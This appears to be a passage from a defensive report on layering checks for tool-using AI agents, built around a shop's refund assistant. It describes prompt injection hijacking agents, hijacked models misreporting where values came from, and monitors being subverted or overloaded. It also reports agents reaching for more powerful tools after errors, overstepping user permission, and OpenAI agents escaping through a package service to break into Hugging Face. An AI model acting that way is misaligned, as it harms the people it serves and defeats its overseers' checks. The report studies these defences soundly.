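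The shop could not split a single refund this way, because the refund agent needs the order that the lookup agent finds. Parallel agents may also compete for the same guard. Persona Guardrail's median delay rose by only about 6 ms from the lightest load to the heaviest, but its 99th percentile rose from 77 to 104 ms.

Slow outliers matter more when a task has more checks. If 1% of checks are slow, the chance of at least one slow check is about 11% for a refund with 12 checks (1 − 0.99¹²) and 63% for a task with 100. In Ge's English test, GPT-4o mini had a median latency of 1.1 seconds and a 99th percentile of 3.7 seconds, so a check in the slowest 1% adds at least 2.5 seconds to the usual wait. Running agents in parallel does not avoid this, because the reply to the customer has to wait for the slowest agent.

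Slow checks tend to occur together when a system is busy, but this calculation assumes they are independent. *Unlocking True Elasticity for the Cloud-Native Era with Dandelion* (2025) reports that, in tests of Firecracker on a 16-core server, response times became increasingly unstable above 2,800 requests per second because new virtual machines competed with running ones for the processor. At the shop, most refunds might go smoothly all year and then many might be slow on the day after a big sale, which testing the guard only at quiet times would not reveal.

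### Checking before or after an action

AgentWall and StepGuard check actions before they run, which can prevent harm but makes the agent wait. A refund must be checked this way because the shop may be unable to get the money back.

AgentRedGuard scans between actions, after the lookup agent has read the order or email but before the main agent's model receives the result. This works well for read-only tools, because the damage usually comes from what the agent does with the text. It would be useless as the only check on the refund tool, because that tool responds after the money has been sent.

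StepGuard can also review a run after the task is over, which adds nothing to the customer's wait and could help the shop find refunds to investigate. Such a review needs a reliable log. Ge's log took 4.1 ms per record when it waited for the disk, but less than 0.01 ms when it held records in memory and saved them later. The faster method can lose the latest records in a crash, so the shop might save payment records immediately and records of routine lookups later.

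Some actions can be held back until a check has finished. Sandlock can collect a program's file changes separately, then apply or discard them when the program ends. The agent doesn't have to pause for approval of each change, because one check at the end can review them all before they reach the user's real files. The shop could handle replies to customers similarly by having the assistant save drafts and checking only the final version, but it can't hold back a payment that has already reached the bank.

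### When a check times out

If a guard takes too long to respond, the runtime can either allow the call or refuse it. Allowing it keeps the service running, but lets anyone who can overload the guard bypass it. Refusing is safer, but the shop couldn't pay any refunds while the guard was overloaded.

Sandlock refuses an operation when it cannot reliably decide whether to allow it. Persona Guardrail rejects any input above its length limit before the model runs, which affects 2.1% of Uber's production traffic. This keeps the delay predictable for everyone else, but the shop would need another way to handle very long customer complaints.

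The right response to a timed-out check depends on what the call does. If the check on a refund times out, the runtime should hold the refund, retry the check and then pass the case to a member of staff. For an order lookup, retrying and briefly apologising for the delay would probably be enough. The runtime should also apply the hold to every tool that can move money, because Yang, Bu and colleagues found that agents often turned to more powerful tools after ordinary ones returned errors, and an agent might treat a time-out in the same way.

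The time limit for each check has to suit the guard model. With a one-second limit, more than half of GPT-4o mini's checks in Ge's study would have timed out, compared with fewer than 1% of Qwen3.5-4B's. Even a limit set at the 99th percentile of check times would interrupt about 11% of refunds that involve 12 checks. The shop could instead set one limit for the whole refund, so that a slow check can use time left over from faster ones.

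An approval that arrives after the limit should not count, because the order may have changed or staff may already have paid the refund. If the payment service times out, the money may have moved even though no confirmation came back, so the runtime should check whether the first refund went through before trying again. Otherwise, the customer with the $40 kettle could receive $80.

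## How should the defences be combined?

If the refund assistant ran every check on every tool call, it would be slow and would often refuse proper refunds, because most checks block some legitimate actions. The shop therefore has to decide which actions need which checks. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* proposes judging each defence by the attacks it prevents, the legitimate actions it refuses, the delay it adds, the human approvals it needs, the effort of writing its policies, and how well it withstands attackers who adapt to it. A system that refuses everything prevents every attack, so researchers should measure attacks and wrong refusals on the same tasks.

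### What each defence stops and costs

By these criteria, the main defences compare roughly as follows:

| Defence | What it stops | What it misses | Legitimate work it blocks | Delay | Work for the operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow permissions | Actions outside the grant | Wrong refunds within the grant | Tasks nobody foresaw | Microseconds | Defining each grant |
| Sandbox | Access to other files and addresses | Harmful requests to permitted services | Tasks that need an unlisted address | Milliseconds to seconds at the start | Keeping the lists and the sandbox up to date |
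| Fixed rules | A wrong order, amount or card | False facts that satisfy the rules | Very little to about a fifth of tasks | Under 1 ms per call | Writing and revising the rules |
| Data labels, or a plan fixed in advance | Untrusted text that tries to choose the action | Lies inside a permitted value | Often a third of tasks or more | Small for labels, long for some planners | Labelling sources and planning for exceptions |
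| Guard model | Suspicious calls that no rule describes | Attacks written to evade it | 3–29% of harmless calls in Ge's test of language models | Tens of milliseconds to over a second | Choosing, tuning and retesting the model |
| Human approval | Mistakes the reviewer notices | Whatever a tired reviewer approves | Depends on the reviewer | Seconds to hours | Answering every prompt |

Narrow permissions and fixed rules are the best place to start. They add almost no delay, and they still work after an attacker has hijacked the model. Their main drawback is that someone has to decide in advance what a proper action looks like, which is manageable for a shop that already has a refund policy. Guard models and human reviewers are better kept for questions the rules can't settle.

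Where each check runs also matters. *Authorization Architectures* gives the example of a calendar assistant summarising the week's meetings. One invitation contains a request to email the user's salary details to an outside address. A check at the mail service can use only the valid credential and the outside recipient, so it must either block all outside mail or let this message through. A check inside the runtime can use the record of where the request came from, but it cannot stop a sub-agent that reaches the mail service by another route. For the same reasons, the shop needs checks both in the runtime and at the payment service.

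### Agent-Sentry: a judge for the uncertain cases

One way to reduce the delay is to run cheap checks on every action and call a language model only when they are inconclusive. Sequeira, Iqbal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Sentry*, describe a system that does this for actions that change something, such as sending money, but doesn't check tools that only read. For each value in a call, the agent's model has to state whether it came from the user's request, a trusted tool or untrusted text. The call then goes through up to three stages:

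1. A small classifier estimates the probability that the action is malicious, using 17 features such as the share of values from untrusted text. It allows the action if the probability is below 0.33 and blocks it at 0.66 or above.
2. If the probability falls in between, Agent-Sentry looks up sensitive values, such as recipients and account numbers, in a list from earlier legitimate runs. It allows the action if the values are familiar and come from a trusted source.
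3. A language model judges whatever is left. It reads the user's request, the proposed call and short extracts from the untrusted text, and decides whether each value came from ordinary content or from a passage that gives the agent orders.

The classifier settled 96.1% of actions, the list settled 0.8%, and the judge settled the remaining 3.1%. A judgement takes 1.2 seconds and the average run contains two of these actions, so judging all of them would add 2.40 seconds per run, compared with the 0.073 seconds that Agent-Sentry added.

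In tests on 5,380 recorded runs, Agent-Sentry blocked 96.8% of attacks and allowed 96.4% of legitimate runs. The judge alone, with a carefully tuned prompt, blocked 95.4% and allowed 98.0%. The stages save a lot of time without weakening security, but they block slightly more legitimate runs. They also make the system less dependent on the judge's prompt. With a plainer prompt, the same judge blocked only 75.5% of attacks and allowed 82.0% of legitimate runs.

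The refund assistant would probably do worse than these averages. The most similar of the seven test agents is the online shopping agent, which often has to use values from untrusted text. Agent-Sentry sent 15.0% of that agent's actions to the judge, blocked 90.3% of attacks and allowed 93.7% of legitimate runs. At that rate, the judge would add only about 0.36 seconds per run.

### When the cheap check is wrong

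Agent-Sentry's classifier sends a case to the judge only if it classes the case as uncertain. Its "allow" and "block" decisions are final, so the judge cannot correct them when they are wrong.

This matters most when the agent's work changes. Sequeira and colleagues trained the classifier on their own tasks and tested it on tasks from AgentDojo and AgentDyn. Agent-Sentry still blocked 90.9% of attacks, but the share of legitimate runs it allowed fell to 64.4%. Many of the benchmark tasks tell the agent to read a file and pay the bill it describes, so every important value comes from untrusted text, as it would in an attack. The same is true of a request such as "Handle today's refund emails".

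Sequeira and colleagues also built a version that replaces the trained classifier with hand-designed checks. It needs fewer examples but sends 31.0% of actions to the judge, which adds 0.74 seconds per run. It also allows any action that matches none of its rules, so an unfamiliar attack could pass without review.

They compared both versions with Progent and CaMeL on the two benchmarks:

| System | Attacks blocked | Legitimate runs allowed | Time per run |
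|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-Sentry, trained classifier | 91.2% | 69.1% | 4.30 s |
| Agent-Sentry, hand-designed checks | 93.2% | 87.1% | 5.46 s |
| Progent | 88.4% | 93.7% | 4.26 s |
| CaMeL | 99.3% | 31.0% | 26.60 s |

The paper's summary gives better figures for Agent-Sentry than the table does, with 94.3% of attacks blocked and 95.1% of legitimate runs allowed. Those figures come from testing the hand-designed version on the same runs it was fitted to. Sequeira and colleagues defend this by arguing that people write rules for Progent and CaMeL with access to the whole benchmark. The table's figures are a better guide to performance on new tasks, and they show no clear winner between Agent-Sentry and Progent.

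In the larger set of 5,380 runs, Progent allowed only 69.2% of the legitimate ones. Sequeira and colleagues explain that the same email address was a proper recipient in some tasks and the attacker's target in others, so no fixed list of recipients could be right for both. However, they gave Progent one policy per agent. Progent can also write rules for each request, which should handle this case better.

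Agent-Sentry's other weak point is that it relies on the agent's own model to report where each value came from. A hijacked model could attribute an attacker's account number to the user. Agent-Sentry searches the untrusted text for exact copies of the value, which catches the simplest false attributions, but Sequeira and colleagues acknowledge that this only reduces the problem. They also expect the judge to miss a fake invoice that looks just like a real one.

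### Why people approve too much

People stop reading approval prompts when they are asked about every action, so asking them may not be safer than trusting a classifier. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask by default before it ran a command or changed a file. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these prompts. Most of the commands were probably harmless, so this figure alone does not prove that users were careless.

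An experiment in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives stronger evidence. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

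The testers may have been less careful than ordinary users because they were not working on their own projects and had less to lose, but that does not explain why their performance declined during a session. Developers also avoid the prompts altogether, with a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions starting in a mode that skips permission checks.

Anthropic's response was "auto mode", which became the default on most individual and team plans in August 2026. The agent can read files, search, and edit files inside the project without approval, partly because developers can review and reverse the edits later. A model checks riskier actions, such as running commands, making web requests and starting sub-agents. It blocked 937 (89%) of the 1,053 dangerous commands that the testers faced.

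The check starts with a quick yes-or-no verdict. If the verdict is to block, the model reasons about the action before making a final decision. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff, this second step cut wrong blocks from 8.5% to 0.4%. But it raised the share of dangerous actions that got through from 6.6% to 17%, in a small sample of 52 real cases. When it let a dangerous action through, the model had usually identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a code change has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

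Claude Code's quick check can therefore give final approval to an action but can't make the final decision to block one. This suits a coding assistant, because constant wrong blocks would lead users to skip the checks again. For a payment, the shop might prefer the opposite, where the quick check's blocks are final and its approvals are checked again.

Auto mode also limits how many times an agent can keep trying after being blocked. After each block, Claude Code instructs the agent to look for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, it prompts the user, or stops if no user is available. The refund assistant could copy this rule, so that an agent with a hijacked model couldn't keep trying different versions of the same refund indefinitely.

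Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. This fits the experiment, in which the testers were most alert when they had seen few prompts.

### Execute, ask or refuse

If a guard model can only label actions safe or unsafe, neither label fits an action that is harmless in itself but that the user may not want. Chen, Hu and Wang (2026), in *SAFETY SENTRY*, trained a small, 4-billion-parameter model to choose between executing the action, asking the user and refusing. The model's input is the task, the agent's earlier steps, the proposed action and any notes on the user's preferences.

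The model gives each choice a probability. If "refuse" has the highest, Safety Sentry refuses. Otherwise, it compares the other two:

*q* = *p*(execute) / (*p*(execute) + *p*(ask))

It executes the action if *q* is at least as high as the operator's threshold, and asks if *q* is lower. Suppose the model gives a refund a probability of 0.60 for "execute", 0.30 for "ask" and 0.10 for "refuse". Then *q* is 0.67. The refund would go ahead with a threshold of 0.50, but the assistant would ask first with a threshold of 0.78. Chen and colleagues found that 0.78 gave the best balance of errors for a password store and 0.38 for a support-ticket system. Changing the threshold does not require retraining and never overrides a refusal.

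Safety Sentry made the right choice in 91.02% of 1,436 test steps. It asked in 5.05% of the cases where it should have gone ahead, and went ahead in 4.96% of those where it should have asked. The best general-purpose model, Claude Opus 4.7, scored 72.70%, but Chen and colleagues had not trained it on their definitions of the three choices.

On an email service it was not trained on, Safety Sentry's accuracy fell to 85.35% and its rate of unnecessary questions rose to 16.49%. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 80.81% on that service, so familiarity with the services accounted for much of Safety Sentry's advantage.

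Safety Sentry took 1.57 seconds per step, compared with 3.75 seconds for the agent itself, so it would add about 19 seconds to a refund with 12 tool calls. Unnecessary questions would be a bigger problem. If all 12 calls were proper and errors were independent, 46% of refunds would trigger at least one unnecessary question at the lower error rate, and about 88% would at the rate for the unfamiliar email service. Using Safety Sentry on only two calls per refund would cut these figures to about 10% and 30%, and the delay to about 3 seconds.

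### One approval, two refunds

A careful approval can still lead to a duplicate payment. Shah and Kathrotia point to research showing that one approval can authorise several actions when an agent retries, changes its plan, delegates or restarts after a crash. Giving each attempt a token that works only once does not help if the agent can get a new token for every attempt. With the kettle, this might happen as follows:

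1. The manager approves a $40 refund on order 1182.
2. The payment agent gets a token and sends the refund. The money moves, but the runtime crashes before it records the result.
3. The runtime restores an earlier copy of the conversation, which contains the approval but not the payment.
4. The payment agent asks for another token. The approval still looks unused, so the broker issues one, and the customer receives a second $40.

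The broker can solve this by keeping a permanent count of how often each approval has led to an action. The count must be stored outside the conversation so that restoring an earlier copy of the conversation cannot reset it.

The broker should increase the count before it sends the payment. If it sent the payment first, a crash between the two steps would allow a second payment. Counting first can leave an approved refund unpaid, but the shop can find such cases by comparing its records with the payment service's. An unpaid refund is also easier to correct than a duplicate one.

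In a test by Shah and Kathrotia, recording an action this way took a median of only 22.1 microseconds. They also planted faults in 120 agent runs, including 20 with reused approvals. Their full set of records, which includes approval counts, revealed 98.3% of the faults, while a log of tool calls alone revealed 16.7%. Shah and Kathrotia designed both the faults and the records, so the 98.3% figure is probably optimistic.

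### Which refund actions need a person?

*Authorization Architectures* recommends sorting actions by risk. Reading would need only narrow permissions and a log, medium-risk actions would need a check at the service, and a person would have to approve payments, outside messages, deletions and changes to permissions. With the refund assistant, staff would have to approve every refund and every reply. Anthropic's experiment suggests that they would soon do so without looking.

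The shop can reserve people's attention for unusual cases by dividing the actions more finely:

| Action | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Read an email, or look up the sender's own order | Pass after fixed checks | It changes nothing, and the rules limit which records the agent can open. |
| Save a draft reply | Pass | The shop can still discard it. |
| Refund an order that the warehouse has marked as damaged | Pass after fixed rules | The order, amount and card all come from the shop's records. |
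| Send a reply | Guard model | Fixed rules cannot reliably tell whether the text reveals another customer's details. |
| Refund an order with no record of damage | Person | The only evidence is the customer's word, which a model cannot verify. |
| Refund an order a second time, or above the usual limit | Person | It may be a duplicate, and a mistake would cost more. |
| Pay a different card, or change the shop's payout account | Refuse | No refund task needs it. |

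The manager still authorises the routine refunds by approving the morning's batch and setting its limits. If 180 of a day's 200 refunds matched the warehouse's records, staff would have only 20 to review. A mistake in those records would lead directly to a wrong refund, so staff should also check a sample of the automatic refunds afterwards.

The approval prompt should contain enough information for an informed decision. *Authorization Architectures* recommends showing the action, its details and the sources that influenced it, with options to approve it once, narrow it, edit it or refuse. A prompt for the kettle refund might read: "Refund $40 to the card that paid for order 1182. The customer reports damage. The warehouse has no record of it."

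Staff might also review the 20 unusual refunds in one list. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes but only 3% of single permission requests, which suggests that people examine a complete plan more carefully. They may also reject plans because the proposed work is poor, so the shop would have to test whether a list helps its staff notice bad refunds.

### Do the layers fail independently?

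Combining defences helps most when they fail on different attacks. If two checks each miss 10% of attacks and their misses are unrelated, only 1% of attacks get past both. If they miss the same attacks, 10% still get through.

Anthropic's experiment allows a rough test of this, because the testers and auto mode faced the same commands. The testers refused about 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked, but only 6 (about 5%) of the 116 that it missed. The commands that auto mode missed were evidently harder for people to recognise too. Adding the testers' refusals to auto mode's would have raised the number stopped from 937 to 943 of the 1,053 commands. Fresh reviewers who see few prompts might add more.

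Two checks are less likely to miss the same attack if they use different information. In auto mode, one check scans web pages, files and other tool results for hidden instructions and warns the agent. A second check reviews the agent's proposed actions. It receives only those actions and the user's messages, not the tool results or the agent's explanations. An attacker's text therefore cannot influence the second check directly, although a hijacked agent can still propose an action that looks like something the user wanted.

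Agent-Sentry's stages are less independent, because the classifier, the list and the judge all use the agent's own report of where each value came from. An error in that report can lead to wrong decisions at all three stages. The refund assistant has a similar weakness in the warehouse's records. If an attacker could mark an order as damaged, the permission check, the fixed rules and a reviewer who relied on the same record would probably all approve the refund.

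The benefit of an extra layer is hard to measure when the model already resists nearly every attack. Anthropic commissioned a test of 72 prompt injection scenarios, with ten attempts at each, against three of its newest models. No attack succeeded with auto mode on, but an average of 0.09% succeeded with auto mode and other permission checks off, so auto mode had very little left to stop. Willison, a software developer who had predicted a security disaster involving coding agents in 2026, welcomed the result but did not treat the problem as solved. The attackers had prepared their attacks against an older model, so the test does not show how well auto mode would stop attackers who adapted to it.

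### More layers mean more software to attack

Every new layer can have flaws. Failed permission checks are the most common known weakness in OpenClaw, and the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face first escaped through a package service that was meant to remove their need for direct internet access. Checks that use a language model have a further risk because they often have to read the attacker's text. Parkinson and colleagues note that attackers can subvert model-based monitors, and Shah and Kathrotia recommend using fixed checks wherever possible for a similar reason.

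An attacker might also overload a check instead of deceiving it. *Authorization Architectures* describes how someone could deliberately trigger many borderline actions that each need the slow, thorough check. In the refund assistant, many ambiguous emails could fill the guard model's queue or the staff's review list and delay everyone else's refunds. Limiting reviews per customer would help, although attackers can use many addresses.

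Layers also need maintenance, and an update can introduce new mistakes. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked auto mode with synthetic examples, and Anthropic strengthened it in response. In a new test, the updated auto mode caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but it missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. The shop would need to rerun its own tests after every update, and Agent-Sentry's classifier would need new examples whenever the assistant's work changed.

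Old settings can also make a new layer of defence ineffective. Many Claude Code users had created rules that approved almost any command in advance. Anthropic made auto mode ignore the broadest of these rules because they would have let dangerous commands skip the new check.

These are good reasons to use few layers, but they apply more to some layers than others. A check that can only refuse actions gives an attacker no new permissions if it fails. It may block proper refunds or expose the data it reads, but it cannot send money. A compromised broker that issues payment tokens is much more dangerous, so the broker should be small enough for someone to review completely. The shop should also apply its fixed rules after the guard model's decision, so that they block any refund above the limit even if an attacker tricks the model into approving it.

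For the refund assistant, narrow permissions, fixed rules and a sandbox for opening attachments would be a sensible minimum. A guard model to check replies is worth adding because fixed rules cannot reliably judge their content. A second guard model that reads the same text would be harder to justify unless tests showed it caught attacks the first one missed.

### What official guidance recommends

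Official guidance says more about accountability than about how to combine these checks. *Authorization Architectures* summarises several of the main documents:

| Source | Status | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) | Voluntary framework and a concept paper | Auditing throughout risk management, and logs that agents cannot tamper with |
| Singapore's framework for agentic AI | Government guidance | Actions that people can trace and audit |
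| European Union's AI Act | Binding law | For high-risk systems, automatic logs and people who can monitor, intervene and interrupt |
| Cloud Security Alliance | Industry recommendations | Short-lived tokens, trusted registries, limits on delegation between agents, and audit trails |

All four call for a reliable record of what an agent did, but they differ in how specific they are and whether they are binding. The Cloud Security Alliance names particular controls, while the AI Act sets out what a system must achieve and leaves the design to its provider. The Act's strictest duties apply only to high-risk uses in areas such as employment, education and essential services, so an ordinary shop's refund assistant would probably fall outside them.

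NIST's concept paper focuses on problems that existing company systems handle poorly, including how to identify agents and prove who authorised an action. OWASP's list of ten risks, which includes excessive agency and supply-chain flaws, covers the subject from the developer's side. A shop using OWASP's list would probably start by reducing the assistant's permissions and checking its software packages, while one using NIST's paper would start with identities and logs. The shop needs both, so that permissions limit which refunds the assistant can issue and logs show who approved them.

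The AI Act requires that people can interrupt a high-risk system. *Authorization Architectures* argues that a consent screen at the start is therefore not enough, because staff must also be able to stop a task that is already running. In the refund assistant, the broker can stop a running task by revoking the batch's tokens.

Many organisations do not yet meet the basic requirement that agents' actions be traceable. In a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and the company Strata, only 28% of respondents said they could trace an agent's actions to a responsible person in all their systems. The respondents may not be typical, but a shop could check its own systems by picking one of last month's refunds and trying to find out who authorised it.
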